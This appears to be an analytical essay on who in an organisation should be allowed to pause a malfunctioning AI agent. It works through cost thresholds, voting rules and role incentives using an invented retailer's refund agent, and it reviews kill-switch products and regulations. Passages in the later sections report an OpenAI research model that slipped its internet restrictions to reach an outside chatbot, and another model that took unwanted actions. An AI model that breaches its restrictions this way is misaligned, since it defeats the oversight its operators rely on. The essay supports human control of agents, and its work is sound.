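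The retailer can reduce this risk by letting the support worker declare an incident herself. Declaring an incident doesn't halt anything, so a mistaken declaration takes up only ten minutes of a few people's time on a call. She should become commander only if she has the training, although at Google the person who declares an incident typically takes that role. If a call has no commander, PagerDuty has any trained person on it ask whether one is present and, if nobody answers, announce that they are taking command.

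Declaring an incident also takes time. In another of Google's cases, an engineer in London received an alert at 6:41 a.m. that customers could not create new clusters, the groups of machines that run their software. She checked that real customers were affected and declared an incident at 7:06. A 25-minute delay would cost the retailer $75,000.

She became commander by default but did not set up the separate roles, and the first responders each investigated on their own. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined without finding a cause, and she handed command to a more experienced colleague, who assigned the roles. Customers in Europe could not create clusters for a total of 6 hours and 40 minutes. Google's review also faulted the team for having no quick, general remedy prepared. A commander at the retailer would have the same difficulty if no switch for refunds existed, because they would have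 no useful order to give.

### A commander who doesn't know the business

PagerDuty's commanders rely on experts for technical facts, and the retailer's would too. But a commander may not know which expert to ask. An engineer in command, for example, might close the incident after confirming that the payment system works.

The shift leader avoids this because she knows the refund policy. When an engineer commands, the procedure should have him consult the support worker first, even though she is the most junior person on the call. PagerDuty's practice of asking for strong objections gives her a chance to object, but only if the commander asks her by name.

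### Faults too slow for an emergency call

Incident command assumes an emergency with a beginning and an end. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds five pairs of shoes a day at $100 each. Over a year, that adds up to about $180,000, as much as Friday's fault costs in an hour, but nobody would call in colleagues over a single day's errors. The retailer needs another way to decide when small errors have added up to too many.

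Google's engineers use an error budget to decide when to stop changing a service. A service has a target, such as handling 99.9% of requests properly, and the budget is the share that may fail. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, so a 99.9% target allows 1,000 failures. If more fail, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its target, because changes to the software cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

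The policy is a short signed document. Thurgood's example names its author, reviewer and approver, and sets a review date about a year later. Security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs may go out during a freeze. These exceptions are written into the policy, so nobody can grant one as a favour. If people disagree about the count or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

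The policy helps mainly because people agree to the limit in advance. A product owner who doesn't yet know whose release the limit will block has less reason to bargain for a lenient one. When the budget runs out, people argue about a number instead of her judgement or an engineer's nerves. Thurgood says the policy is not a punishment and gives a team permission to concentrate on reliability.

A freeze can cause problems too. Google (2018) warns that if developers keep building features they can't release, the changes pile up, and a run of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends. The retailer would have the same problem if nobody could edit the agent's instructions for a month and everybody saved up changes. Thurgood's example does let a team keep building features in some cases, for instance if a company-wide network failure used up its budget.

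### On time and wrong

The refund agent's error budget has to count wrong refunds as failures. The usual monitoring records a failure only when a request goes unanswered, takes too long or returns an error. If the agent promptly issues a wrong refund and the payment goes through, the monitoring records a success and the error budget doesn't shrink.

Thurgood's policy partly covers this. It requires the team to work on reliability if the monitoring miscategorized errors that would have broken the target. But somebody first has to find those errors, and the policy doesn't assign anyone to look for them.

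The retailer could instead count refunds that break its policy. Suppose the agent normally grants 20,000 refunds in four weeks and the target is 99.9% correct. The error budget is then 20 wrong refunds. Friday's fault, at 30 wrong refunds a minute, would use that up in 40 seconds, so the commander would learn nothing new from the budget during a fast fault. The budget is useful for catching slow faults, such as the five bad refunds a day.

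Staff can't read 20,000 chats, but they can read a random sample of 200. If the agent is exactly on target, the sample will contain at least one wrong refund about 18% of the time, so one is weak evidence of a problem. It will contain two or more less than 2% of the time, so two is a fair trigger. With five wrong refunds a day, 0.7% of the total, a sample of 200 will contain two or more about 41% of the time. Reading 400 raises that to about 77%, but an agent that is on target will then set off the trigger about 6% of the time.

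The consequence also has to change, because Thurgood's freeze stops new releases but leaves the current version running, and at the retailer the current version is making the mistakes. The retailer's policy should instead restrict the agent, for example by requiring a person to approve every refund above $50 until a fresh sample meets the target. Repairs to the agent's instructions should count as urgent fixes so that the freeze doesn't delay them.

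Disputes about an agent's decisions will also differ from disputes about outages. The chief technology officer can judge whether a server failed, but whether a lightly scuffed pair of shoes counts as worn is a question about the refund policy. Someone responsible for that policy, and not for the sales the agent brings in, should settle it.

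## Should one person be able to pause an agent alone?

On Friday evening, the retailer lost less when the support worker could pause refunds herself than when she had to ask, but she was right that time. If the odd refunds had come from a promotion nobody had told her about, pausing them would have cost the retailer sales for no benefit. To decide whether she should have this power, the retailer has to weigh how often people pause refunds needlessly, how often they fail to pause them when they should, and what each error costs.

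### How likely a fault has to be

Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty, given what the person deciding knows. Let C be the loss from pausing a sound agent for an hour, and H the extra cost of leaving a faulty one running for that hour. Pausing is a mistake only if the agent is sound, so it costs (1 − p) × C on average. Carrying on is a mistake only if the agent is faulty, so it costs p × H. Pausing is the cheaper choice when

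p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to **p > C / (C + H)**.

For the retailer, C is $20,000 and H is $180,000, so the break-even probability is 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%. If the chance of a fault is 5%, pausing costs $19,000 on average and carrying on costs $9,000. At 20%, pausing costs $16,000 and carrying on costs $36,000.

Someone who pauses the agent whenever the chance of a fault is just over 10% will be wrong about nine times in ten. The retailer will still break even, because nine hours of needless pauses cost $180,000, the same as one hour of a fault that nobody stops. A manager who counted only the wrong pauses would think this person was careless.

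The threshold depends on how much of the agent is paused. If switching off refunds while the agent keeps selling costs $2,000 an hour in staff time and annoyed customers, the break-even probability is 2,000 / 182,000, or about 1.1%. The length of the pause doesn't affect the threshold as long as C and H grow at the same rate. People in different jobs will put different values on C and H, so they will disagree about the threshold even when they agree about the evidence.

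### Whether one alarm is enough

Whether one person's alarm clears the 10% bar depends on how reliable she is. In this example, the agent is faulty in 1% of hours, and an attentive employee spots 60% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the hours when the agent is working properly. The retailer and these rates are invented.

In 10,000 hours, the agent is faulty for 100, and she raises the alarm in 60 of them. It is sound for the other 9,900, and she raises the alarm in 198 of them. So 60 of her 258 alarms, or 23%, are real. If the retailer has only her alarm to go on, it should pause the agent.

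Suppose four equally attentive colleagues have each checked independently and seen nothing wrong. She would be the only one of the five to raise the alarm in about 1.5 of the hours with a fault and 183 of the hours without one. The chance of a fault is therefore 0.8%, and the retailer should keep the agent running.

Her colleagues' silence suggests she is wrong only if they have also looked. Nobody else had read the three chats on Friday, so the product owner's silence over dinner was no evidence that the refunds were sound.

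### Six rules for five people

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled how an organisation's structure turns individual errors into collective ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984) compares a "polyarchy", where a project goes ahead if either of two people accepts it, with a "hierarchy", where both must accept it. The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees of any size, in which a project needs a set number of approvals. The people in these models all want the same thing and differ only in judgement.

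The same argument can apply to a pause instead of a project. Suppose five people at the retailer each judge the agent independently, with the 60% and 2% rates above.

| Rule | Faults caught | Sound hours with a false pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may pause | 0% | 0% |
| Any one of the five may pause | 99% | 9.6% |
| One named person may pause | 60% | 2% |
| Two named people must agree | 36% | 0.04% |
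| Any two of the five must agree | 91% | 0.38% |
| Any three of the five must agree | 68% | 0.008% |

If any one of five people can pause the agent, the chance that all five miss a fault is 0.4⁵, or 1%, and the chance that nobody raises a false alarm in an hour without a fault is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. If two named people must agree, the chance that both spot a fault is 0.6², or 36%, and the chance that both raise a false alarm is 0.02², or 0.04%. If three of five must agree, the 68% chance of catching a fault is the sum of the chances that exactly three people spot it (34.6%), exactly four do (25.9%) and all five do (7.8%).

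A rule's hourly cost is 1% × the share of faults missed × $180,000, plus 99% × the share of false pauses × the cost of a false pause. The table assumes that a missed fault runs for the full hour and that a caught fault costs nothing.

| Rule | Missed faults | False pauses of an hour | Total per hour | Total if false pauses last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may pause | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
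| Any one of five | $18 | $1,902 | $1,921 | $335 |
| One named person | $720 | $396 | $1,116 | $786 |
| Two named people | $1,152 | $8 | $1,160 | $1,153 |
| Any two of five | $157 | $76 | $233 | $169 |
| Any three of five | $571 | $2 | $573 | $572 |

(Some totals differ by a dollar because of rounding.)

If a false pause lasts an hour, letting any one of the five pause the whole agent is worse than having no pause at all, because together they would halt a sound agent about 16 times a week. If someone lifts false pauses within 10 minutes, losses under the any-one rule are less than a fifth as large, and it beats the three-of-five rule. The two rules perform equally well when a false pause lasts about 17 minutes.

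Requiring any two of the five beats every other rule in both columns. The any-one rule does better only if false pauses end within about four and a half minutes. The second alarm matters because pausing breaks even at a 10% chance of a fault. That chance is 0.8% when one person raises an alarm and the other four look and disagree, but 38% when two raise alarms and three disagree.

Sah and Stiglitz reach the same answer using a ratio they call β, which here is (1 − p) × C divided by p × H and equals 1 at the break-even probability. When β is 1 and people are equally likely to make either kind of error, a simple majority is best. At the retailer, β is 11 because faults are rare, which favours requiring more approvals. But people miss faults far more often than they imagine them, which favours requiring fewer. Taking both into account, the formula gives two approvals.

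The result depends on how rare faults are. If the agent is faulty in one hour in a thousand, requiring three of the five to agree costs about $59 an hour, and requiring two costs $92.

Requiring two *named* people does badly because neither has a substitute. A chain of command does worse. If the support worker has to convince the engineer, who then has to convince the product owner, the retailer pauses the agent only when all three recognise the fault, which happens 22% of the time. That figure doesn't account for the time the phone calls take.

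### The most alarmed person decides

The any-one rule fails because of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In the situations they describe, each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. All of them mean well, and each relies on their own estimate of whether the step would do good. The estimates contain random errors but are not biased towards acting overall. If the step is harmful, it still happens as soon as one person overestimates its value enough to act, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

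One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not. In their model, if a step is harmful by one standard deviation of the errors people make in judging it, a single person wrongly takes it about 16% of the time. If any one of four people can take the step alone, the chance rises to about half.

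In an hour when the agent is working properly, each of the retailer's five staff has a 2% chance of pausing it needlessly, so the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. If the retailer gives the same power to 40 support workers with the same false-alarm rate, that chance rises to 55%.

The same thing happens in reverse when any one person can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ten fund managers who must all agree, so one doubter can stop a grant the other nine support. If any of the retailer's five staff could block a pause, the agent would keep running whenever one of them thought it was fine, and the retailer would catch under 8% of faults. Companies worry about employees who pause too readily but tend to overlook how many managers can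 block a pause.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues offer three kinds of remedy, and each has a counterpart at the retailer.

If there is time, people can pool what they know before anyone acts. They can also set a higher threshold for acting by asking what they would believe if they were the most alarmed person in the group. In the model, with the usual bell-curve assumptions, the best threshold rises quickly with the size of the group, even if its members never communicate. The support worker would therefore ask whether her colleagues have read the same chats. If they have, and nobody else has complained, her chance of being right falls from 23% to 0.8%. Few people will do this arithmetic in the moment, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can follow the method exactly.

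The third remedy is to let someone else decide, regardless of one's own view. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as "the tallest person decides", removes the group's bias towards acting, because the number of people no longer matters. A rota that names one person for each hour does the same and lets the company choose someone better qualified. In the retailer's table, letting one named person decide costs $1,116 an hour, compared with $1,921 when any one of five can. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a majority vote does better than the tallest person and nearly as well as a group that knew the true value. Voting works if people's errors are at least partly independent.

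They raise an obvious objection to their own proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may mostly remember the times when acting alone turned out well. They also accept that discouraging people from acting alone can make matters worse where something else already discourages them.

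Workers at Ford's Dearborn truck plant pulled the cord only twice a week. If the retailer's staff are as reluctant, their real false-alarm rate is far below 2% and they miss many more than 40% of faults. Requiring a second signature would then guard against false alarms, which the retailer rarely has.

### What undoing a pause is worth

The usual reply to the unilateralist's curse is that a pause can be undone. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the problem is milder when people can undo a step, but say it remains because undoing the step takes effort, the harm may come before anyone notices, and people who disagree may keep reversing one another.

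For the retailer, cutting false pauses from an hour to 10 minutes lowers the cost of the any-one rule from $1,921 an hour to $335. This assumes that whoever checks the pause after 10 minutes judges correctly. If they also lift justified pauses, the saving shrinks.

On Friday, the agent's refunds are harder to reverse than a pause. Leaving the agent running "until we know more" lets those refunds continue in order to avoid an interruption that can be undone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate their argument for caution mostly with irreversible steps, so here it is a reason to pause.

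### Five people and one dashboard

The any-two rule performs well because we assumed that all five people look at the agent separately and that each has a 60% chance of spotting a fault. Either assumption could be wrong.

If all five people read the same three chats and reason about them in the same way, they make the same judgement every time. Every rule then gives the same result as one named person deciding alone, 60% and 2%, and a vote only adds delay.

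The result is worse if most of the five look in the wrong place. Suppose four of them watch only the dashboard, which showed no errors on Friday, so each has a 2% chance of raising the alarm whether or not the agent is faulty. The support worker still has a 60% chance of raising it when there is a fault. The retailer's best rule now catches fewer than 5% of faults and costs about $1,790 an hour, almost as much as having no pause at all. Requiring three of the five to agree catches about 0.1%. Letting the support worker pause alone still costs $1,116 an hour, or $786 if somebody checks her false pauses within 10 minutes.

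A second opinion is therefore useful only if the person giving it has seen the evidence. The retailer could require the second voter to open the three chats first, which takes a minute. It should not count a vote against pausing from a manager who has only glanced at a green dashboard.

The rule itself may also change how people judge. Sah and Stiglitz treat error rates as fixed, but note that in reality they depend on how an organisation decides. If the support worker knows that a colleague must confirm her alarm, she may raise it on weaker evidence and rely on him to check. If he assumes that she has already checked, his confirmation adds less protection than an independent judgement would.

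### Waiting for the second vote

Sah and Stiglitz point out that making decisions in sequence adds delay. If each step takes the same time, a committee whose members judge at once is quickest and a chain of command is slowest. Their main results leave out the harm from delay, as do the tables above, in which a vote takes no time.

With 10-minute false pauses, the any-two rule saves the retailer $166 an hour over the any-one rule. A running fault costs $3,000 a minute, but waiting for a second vote matters only in the 0.9% of hours when there is a fault and two people would spot it. Each minute of waiting therefore costs about $27 an hour on average, and a wait of about six minutes cancels the saving. The retailer should ask the second person if she is already in the room, but if she is at dinner and took 35 minutes to reach last time, it should let the first person act alone.

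Delays can also happen when nobody is sure who should decide. In September 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitor caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which led to confusion over whether anyone should stop it, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. At the retailer's rate, a delay that long would cost $450,000. With a clear right to stop the run alone, the reviewer would at least have known the decision was theirs.

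The retailer can also avoid the harm of waiting by letting the support worker pause refunds before the vote, just as the product owner can ask her questions while refunds are paused.

### Pauses that strand people

Some pauses cause damage that resuming the agent doesn't undo. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that depend on it.

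Suppose an airline's agent is rebooking passengers on an evening when a storm has cancelled 40 flights, and somebody pauses it by mistake for half an hour. The last seats on the morning flights go to another airline's customers, and restarting the agent doesn't bring them back. If a false pause and a missed one each cost this airline $180,000 an hour, the break-even probability is 50%. With the same five people, requiring three votes costs about $585 an hour and requiring two costs $841, so the airline should require more evidence than the shoe shop before pausing its agent.

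Making the pause less harmful would be even better. If a team of human agents can take over the queue within minutes, C falls and fewer people need to agree to the pause. A company that hasn't paid for such a team in advance has, in effect, decided that its staff may not pause the agent lightly.

A pause can also catch an agent halfway through a job. According to *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, each action an agent takes in an outside system needs its own reverse step, such as voiding a charge or releasing stock, but developers often don't write one. If the retailer pauses its whole agent after the agent charges a customer's card but before it reserves the shoes, the customer has paid but no shoes are set aside.

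The post advises classifying every tool in advance by whether someone can undo its actions and at what cost. The retailer can use the same list to decide who may pause what. Anyone can safely interrupt a draft email. Only someone who knows how orders work should interrupt an order in progress, or the software should finish such orders before the pause takes effect.

### The smaller the pause, the lower the rank

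Sah and Stiglitz end by remarking that people in important jobs often feel powerless because more important decisions need more people's approval, so each person counts for less. For a pause, more approvals are justified when the decision is important because pausing is expensive, which raises the break-even probability. If the decision is important because the fault is expensive, the break-even probability is lower and fewer approvals are justified. A company that requires a director's approval whenever the stakes are high will also require it when the fault is expensive, and will lose money while it waits.

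The rank required to pause an agent should therefore depend on how much harm the pause would do if the agent turned out to be sound, and on whether lifting the pause would undo that harm. The retailer might settle on something like this.

| Pause | Cost if the agent is sound | Cost of not pausing if it is faulty | Break-even probability | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one $100 refund for an hour | $1 | $100 | 1% | Any support worker, alone |
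| Queue all refunds for 10 minutes | $50 | $30,000 | 0.2% | Any support worker, alone |
| Switch off refunds for an hour | $2,000 | $180,000 | 1.1% | One trained person on shift, alone |
| Pause the whole agent for an hour | $20,000 | $180,000 | 10% | One trained person on shift, unless a colleague who has seen the evidence disagrees |
| Keep the whole agent off from Friday night to Monday morning | $1.2 million | Depends on whether staff can fix the fault or confine it first | Unclear | Two people, or a senior manager |

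The dollar figures for the three smallest pauses are guesses, but the break-even probabilities would stay low even if the true costs were several times higher. If a needless queue costs $50, even 40 support workers with a 2% false-alarm rate would together cost the retailer less than $30 an hour, which it can afford even though the curse still makes needless pauses more likely.

In the weekend row, the break-even probability would still be 10% if both costs kept accruing for 60 hours, but the retailer doesn't have to decide on Friday night whether to keep the agent off all weekend. A faulty agent does no more damage once it is off, so the retailer has time to get a second opinion, and should with $1.2 million at stake. The person who paused the agent at nine o'clock should hand the decision about the rest of the weekend to somebody else while the agent stays off.

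OpenAI already lets software pause individual agent sessions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions during limited internal use. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session and can pause that session. The user then reviews what happened and may continue if it was a false alarm. Frequent false alarms are tolerable because the user, who has the least authority in this process, can quickly undo a pause. However, an impatient user may also resume a session despite a real fault.

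Since the September incident, OpenAI has also had a central system, Control Room, that can cut one research job off from the models it uses. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order the stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. The order needs at most one person because it affects only a single job. OpenAI has not published how many jobs false alerts have ended, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule does more good than harm.

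American agencies recommend a similar split. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the voluntary practices that the national standards institute, NIST, and two security agencies published on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. Software should shut down the affected runs automatically, and the organisation should pause similar agents. Its leaders should be needed only for the decision to restart.

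Vendors sell both drastic and more limited stop switches. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* describes a product that lets an authorised security administrator end a running agent, block it from restarting and cut it off from the company's network. It makes sense to reserve such a drastic stop for a few people, and a security team is the right group to hold it when the cause is a break-in. That arrangement would not have helped on Friday, because the person with the evidence worked in customer support. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a switch that stops a single agent, can be reversed and records who ordered each stop and why. Both accounts rely on the companies' own descriptions of their products.

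After a few months, the retailer could also use the record to count the pauses that turned out to be needless and replace the invented 2% with its own figure. The 60% is harder to measure because a fault that nobody noticed leaves no entry. The planted test conversations that show whether staff still press the button would also give a rough estimate of the 60%.

Companies can also lower the rank required to pause an agent by changing how their agents are set up. If the retailer runs separate agents for sales and refunds, each with its own identity, a support worker who stops the refund agent can't stop sales by accident, so the retailer can trust her to pause the whole refund agent.

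The table doesn't work when nobody knows how far the fault extends. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused all research-cluster work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then examined the remaining work one job at a time to see what could safely resume, at what it calls great cost and delay to its research. A support worker should not be able to pause that much of a company's work. But if refunds keep going out after she uses the smallest switch to queue them, she needs someone on duty who can use the next larger switch without a vote.

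Short pauses can also add up to a long one. If each support worker may queue refunds for 10 minutes, six of them acting in turn can hold refunds for an hour, which none of them may do alone. The retailer should let any worker start the first pause alone, and send a second request for the same complaint to the trained person on shift.

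## Which role should hold the authority: engineer, product owner, risk staff or executive?

At the shoe retailer, any support worker may queue refunds for ten minutes, because doing so by mistake does almost no harm. The right to order most larger pauses went to "one trained person on shift", whose usual job is not specified. The on-call engineer, the product owner, the risk and compliance staff and an executive are all candidates. They differ in what they know, how fast anyone can reach them, and what they lose by getting it wrong.

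In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling treat this kind of question as a choice between moving knowledge and moving decisions. Some knowledge is easy to pass on, such as the rule that the retailer takes back unworn shoes within 30 days. They call knowledge that is hard to pass on specific. The support worker has read thousands of these chats and can often tell from the way customers write that they have worn their shoes for months, but she can't teach that in a phone call. When the knowledge that matters is specific, it is usually easier to give the decision to the person who has it than to pass the knowledge on.

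But that person may want something different from what the company wants. In a market, a right tends to end up with whoever can use it best, because that person will pay the most for it. Employees can't sell their decision rights to one another, so a company has to assign the rights, then measure and reward people so that they use them well. Jensen and Meckling argue that a company should place each decision where poor information and conflicting motives together cost it least.

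### The four roles at 3 a.m.

Suppose the fault starts early on a Wednesday, and at 3 a.m. a support worker reports three odd chats. The retailer sells worldwide, so the costs are the same as on Friday evening. The table shows what happens if only one role may order the pause. I invented the times, but a company could measure its own by phoning everyone on the list one night.

| | On-call engineer | Product owner | Risk staff | Executive |
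|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees first | Errors and slow responses | Sales figures | Samples of past refunds | A summary from someone else |
| Technical access | Every switch | Dashboard only | None | None |
| Time to reach | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 hours | 90 minutes |
| Time to convince | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time to switch off refunds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
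| Loss after the report | $90,000 | $240,000 | $1.14 million | $360,000 |

The engineer does best because the retailer pays him to answer at any hour and he can pause the agent himself. But he doesn't know the refund policy and spends most of the half hour learning it over the phone. If he pauses an agent that was working correctly, the pause is in his name and colleagues will ask about it in the morning, whereas few people will blame an engineer for a mistake about shoe refunds if he leaves a faulty one running.

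The product owner is quicker to convince because she already knows the policy, but she is asleep, and she needs the engineer to carry out her decision. Lost sales appear in her own results within the hour, while the cost of wrong refunds takes longer to appear and may be charged to another department's budget.

Risk staff may recognise the fault from refunds they have checked before, but at this retailer they start work at 9 a.m. Their job is to prevent missed pauses, and nobody judges them on sales, so they lose little beyond some goodwill if they pause the agent unnecessarily.

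The executive answers for both the lost sales and the refunds, so her incentives are the closest to the company's. But she knows the least about the agent and depends on what others tell her.

All four figures assume that the person agrees to the pause once they have heard the evidence, and some of them won't.

### Same evidence, different thresholds

When a false pause costs the retailer $20,000 an hour and failing to pause a faulty agent costs $180,000, pausing the whole agent pays off once the chance of a fault passes 10%. Someone accountable for only part of those costs will have a different break-even point.

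Suppose every lost sale counts against the product owner's target, but the returns department pays for most wrong refunds, so only a sixth of the harm, or $30,000 an hour, counts in her results. Her break-even probability is then 20,000 / (20,000 + 30,000), or 40%. The same calculation works for the other roles, using invented figures for the losses each is accountable for.

| Who decides | Answers for, if the agent was sound | Answers for, if it was faulty | Break-even probability |
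|---|---|---|---|
| The company as a whole | $20,000 | $180,000 | 10% |
| Product owner | $20,000 | $30,000 | 40% |
| Engineer judged on keeping the agent running | $20,000 | $5,000 | 80% |
| Risk staff | $2,000 | $180,000 | 1.1% |
| Executive | $20,000 | $180,000 | 10% |

When one attentive employee raises an alarm and nobody else has looked, the chance of a fault is about 23%. At that probability, pausing for an hour costs the retailer about $15,300 on average, and carrying on costs about $41,900. In the product owner's own results, carrying on costs only about $7,000, so she keeps the agent running. Her decision costs the retailer an extra $26,500 an hour on average, even though she is honest and her arithmetic is correct.

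Risk staff make the opposite mistake and pause too readily. When the chance of a fault is 5%, the retailer should keep the agent running, but risk staff with a threshold of 1.1% would pause it, which costs the company an extra $10,000 an hour on average.

The retailer can correct the product owner's threshold without making her answer for the full $180,000, because her threshold depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If the retailer also charged her with only a sixth of the lost sales, she would weigh $3,333 against $30,000 and break even at 10% again. Most companies would find it easier to move wrong refunds into her budget than to discount her lost sales, and either change has to be in place before the fault occurs.

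### The case for the product owner

There is still a good case for leaving the decision with her. One reason is that she knows things nobody else does. Suppose that on Tuesday afternoon she agreed with a boot maker to refund everyone whose sole came off, however old the boots were. On Wednesday night the agent refunds worn boots, which breaks the written policy but is correct under the new agreement. The support worker, the engineer and the risk staff would all mistake the refunds for errors because they don't know about the agreement.

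She also knows what a pause costs at a given hour. On the busiest sale night of the year, the agent might earn $200,000 an hour. If a fault would cause $180,000 in harm, pausing would be worthwhile only when the probability of a fault exceeded about 53%. On a quiet night when the agent earns $2,000 an hour, the same harm would justify a pause at any probability above 1.1%. Someone who applies a flat 10% threshold on both nights will pause too readily on the busy night and too slowly on the quiet one.

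Shared authority to pause an agent can also weaken accountability. If three other departments can switch off a product owner's agent and she still has to explain the sales figures, she has an excuse for every poor month. She may also watch the agent less closely, since others are watching it too.

Even a product owner who never makes a mistake would cost the retailer more than an attentive employee if her pause took effect 50 minutes into each fault. An employee who acts at once, catches 60% of faults and pauses a sound agent in 2% of hours costs the retailer $1,116 an hour on average. The agent is faulty in 1% of hours, and each fault would cost $150,000 before the product owner's pause took effect, an average of $1,500 an hour. She does better than the employee only if refunds stop within about 37 minutes. She would be much the better choice at her desk on a weekday, when refunds would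 stop within five minutes and the average cost would be $150 an hour, but not at 3 a.m.

She can also share much of what she knows before other people need it. The agreement with the boot maker fits on one line of a shared list of promotions and exceptions, which the night team can check in a minute. If the retailer accepts only listed promotions as a reason to keep refunds running, she will keep the list up to date.

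She can also make some decisions in advance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets which staff records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Terminal 3 sells this technology and the account doesn't include an independent test, but the arrangement suits the retailer. The product owner could set a refund ceiling for each night of the week, which would apply while she was asleep.

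### Why an executive's decision is often somebody else's

Reserving the decision for an executive may change less than it appears to, although the rule is attractive because she answers for both kinds of loss. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) shows why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a boss and a subordinate can each put effort into finding out which projects are worth doing. If the boss finds out, she picks the project. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss does best to approve his proposal if their interests overlap enough, because choosing blindly could end very badly.

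The busier the boss is, the more often the subordinate decides in practice. The retailer's executive, woken at 4:30 a.m., has not read the chats and will probably ask the engineer what he would do. If she has time to look into only one report in ten, she follows his advice on the other nine. When she does, the retailer has waited two hours for a decision the engineer could have made in half an hour.

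If the executive does often overrule the engineer, that causes a problem too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding things out. An engineer whose last three requests to pause were refused will forward the message and go back to bed instead of spending 20 minutes at night learning the refund policy to argue for a fourth.

It makes more sense for an executive to hold formal authority when she has time to inform herself and a lot depends on the decision. One such decision is whether to keep the whole agent off for a weekend, which would cost $1.2 million if the agent is working properly. For shorter pauses, she has more influence by setting the limits beforehand, as she does when she signs an incident commander's letter of authority. In some companies it isn't clear which executive would decide. IT Brew notes that when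 an agent comes built into software the company bought, the vendor and the chief information officer may both claim the authority to pause it.

### What the rules say about who

Several sets of rules deal with halting automated systems, and few name the job of the person who may do it.

Trading firms face the most specific rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that use algorithms to place orders. Under Article 12, such a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Article 2 requires compliance staff to have, at all times, either contact with the people who hold the kill function or direct access to it themselves. They must also be able to reach whoever is responsible for each algorithm, and understand in general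 terms how the algorithms work.

Neither article specifies who decides if a compliance officer wants to cancel the orders and the head of trading doesn't. Compliance staff get a telephone number or a switch, but no explicit right to decide. According to the European Commission's preamble, part of the reasoning is that dividing up tasks should ensure "reduced dependency on a single person or unit". If the retailer copied the rule, it would need someone from its risk staff available whenever the agent runs, which it doesn't have now.

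The kill function is also limited to canceling orders that are still waiting. It would not have reversed the 4 million trades that Knight Capital had already made, and Knight would still have had to disconnect the program that kept sending new orders. At the retailer, the equivalent power would cancel the refunds in the queue but would not stop the agent from granting more.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the person who oversees a high-risk system but doesn't specify their department. Under Article 26(2), a firm that uses such a system will have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. These four requirements are a useful test for other agents too. On Friday evening the engineer lacked the training, the support worker lacked the authority, and the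 product owner lacked support when she was away from her desk. The support shift leader comes closest to meeting them, because the retailer can give her authority with a signature and train her in an afternoon.

American bank regulators used to go further and say which department should have this authority. Their 2011 guidance covered models that, for example, estimate credit risk or price securities. In the copy published by the FDIC (2024), which insures bank deposits, a model's owner is ultimately accountable for its use and performance. Separate control staff measure the risk, monitor limits and manage independent checks, and they "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". If a bank's lending model began approving too many bad loans, control staff could limit its use even if the lending manager disagreed.

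The 2011 guidance also called for banks to track how often staff overrode a model's output and why, because a high rate often meant the model needed rework. The retailer could likewise track justified pauses and treat a high count as a sign that its agent may need rework.

Regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 and dropped the sentence about control staff. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for independent experts to challenge models, and says they should have "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". But it gives nobody an explicit power to restrict a model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the challengers now have to rely on real authority, which they may lose if the head of lending has more influence than they do.

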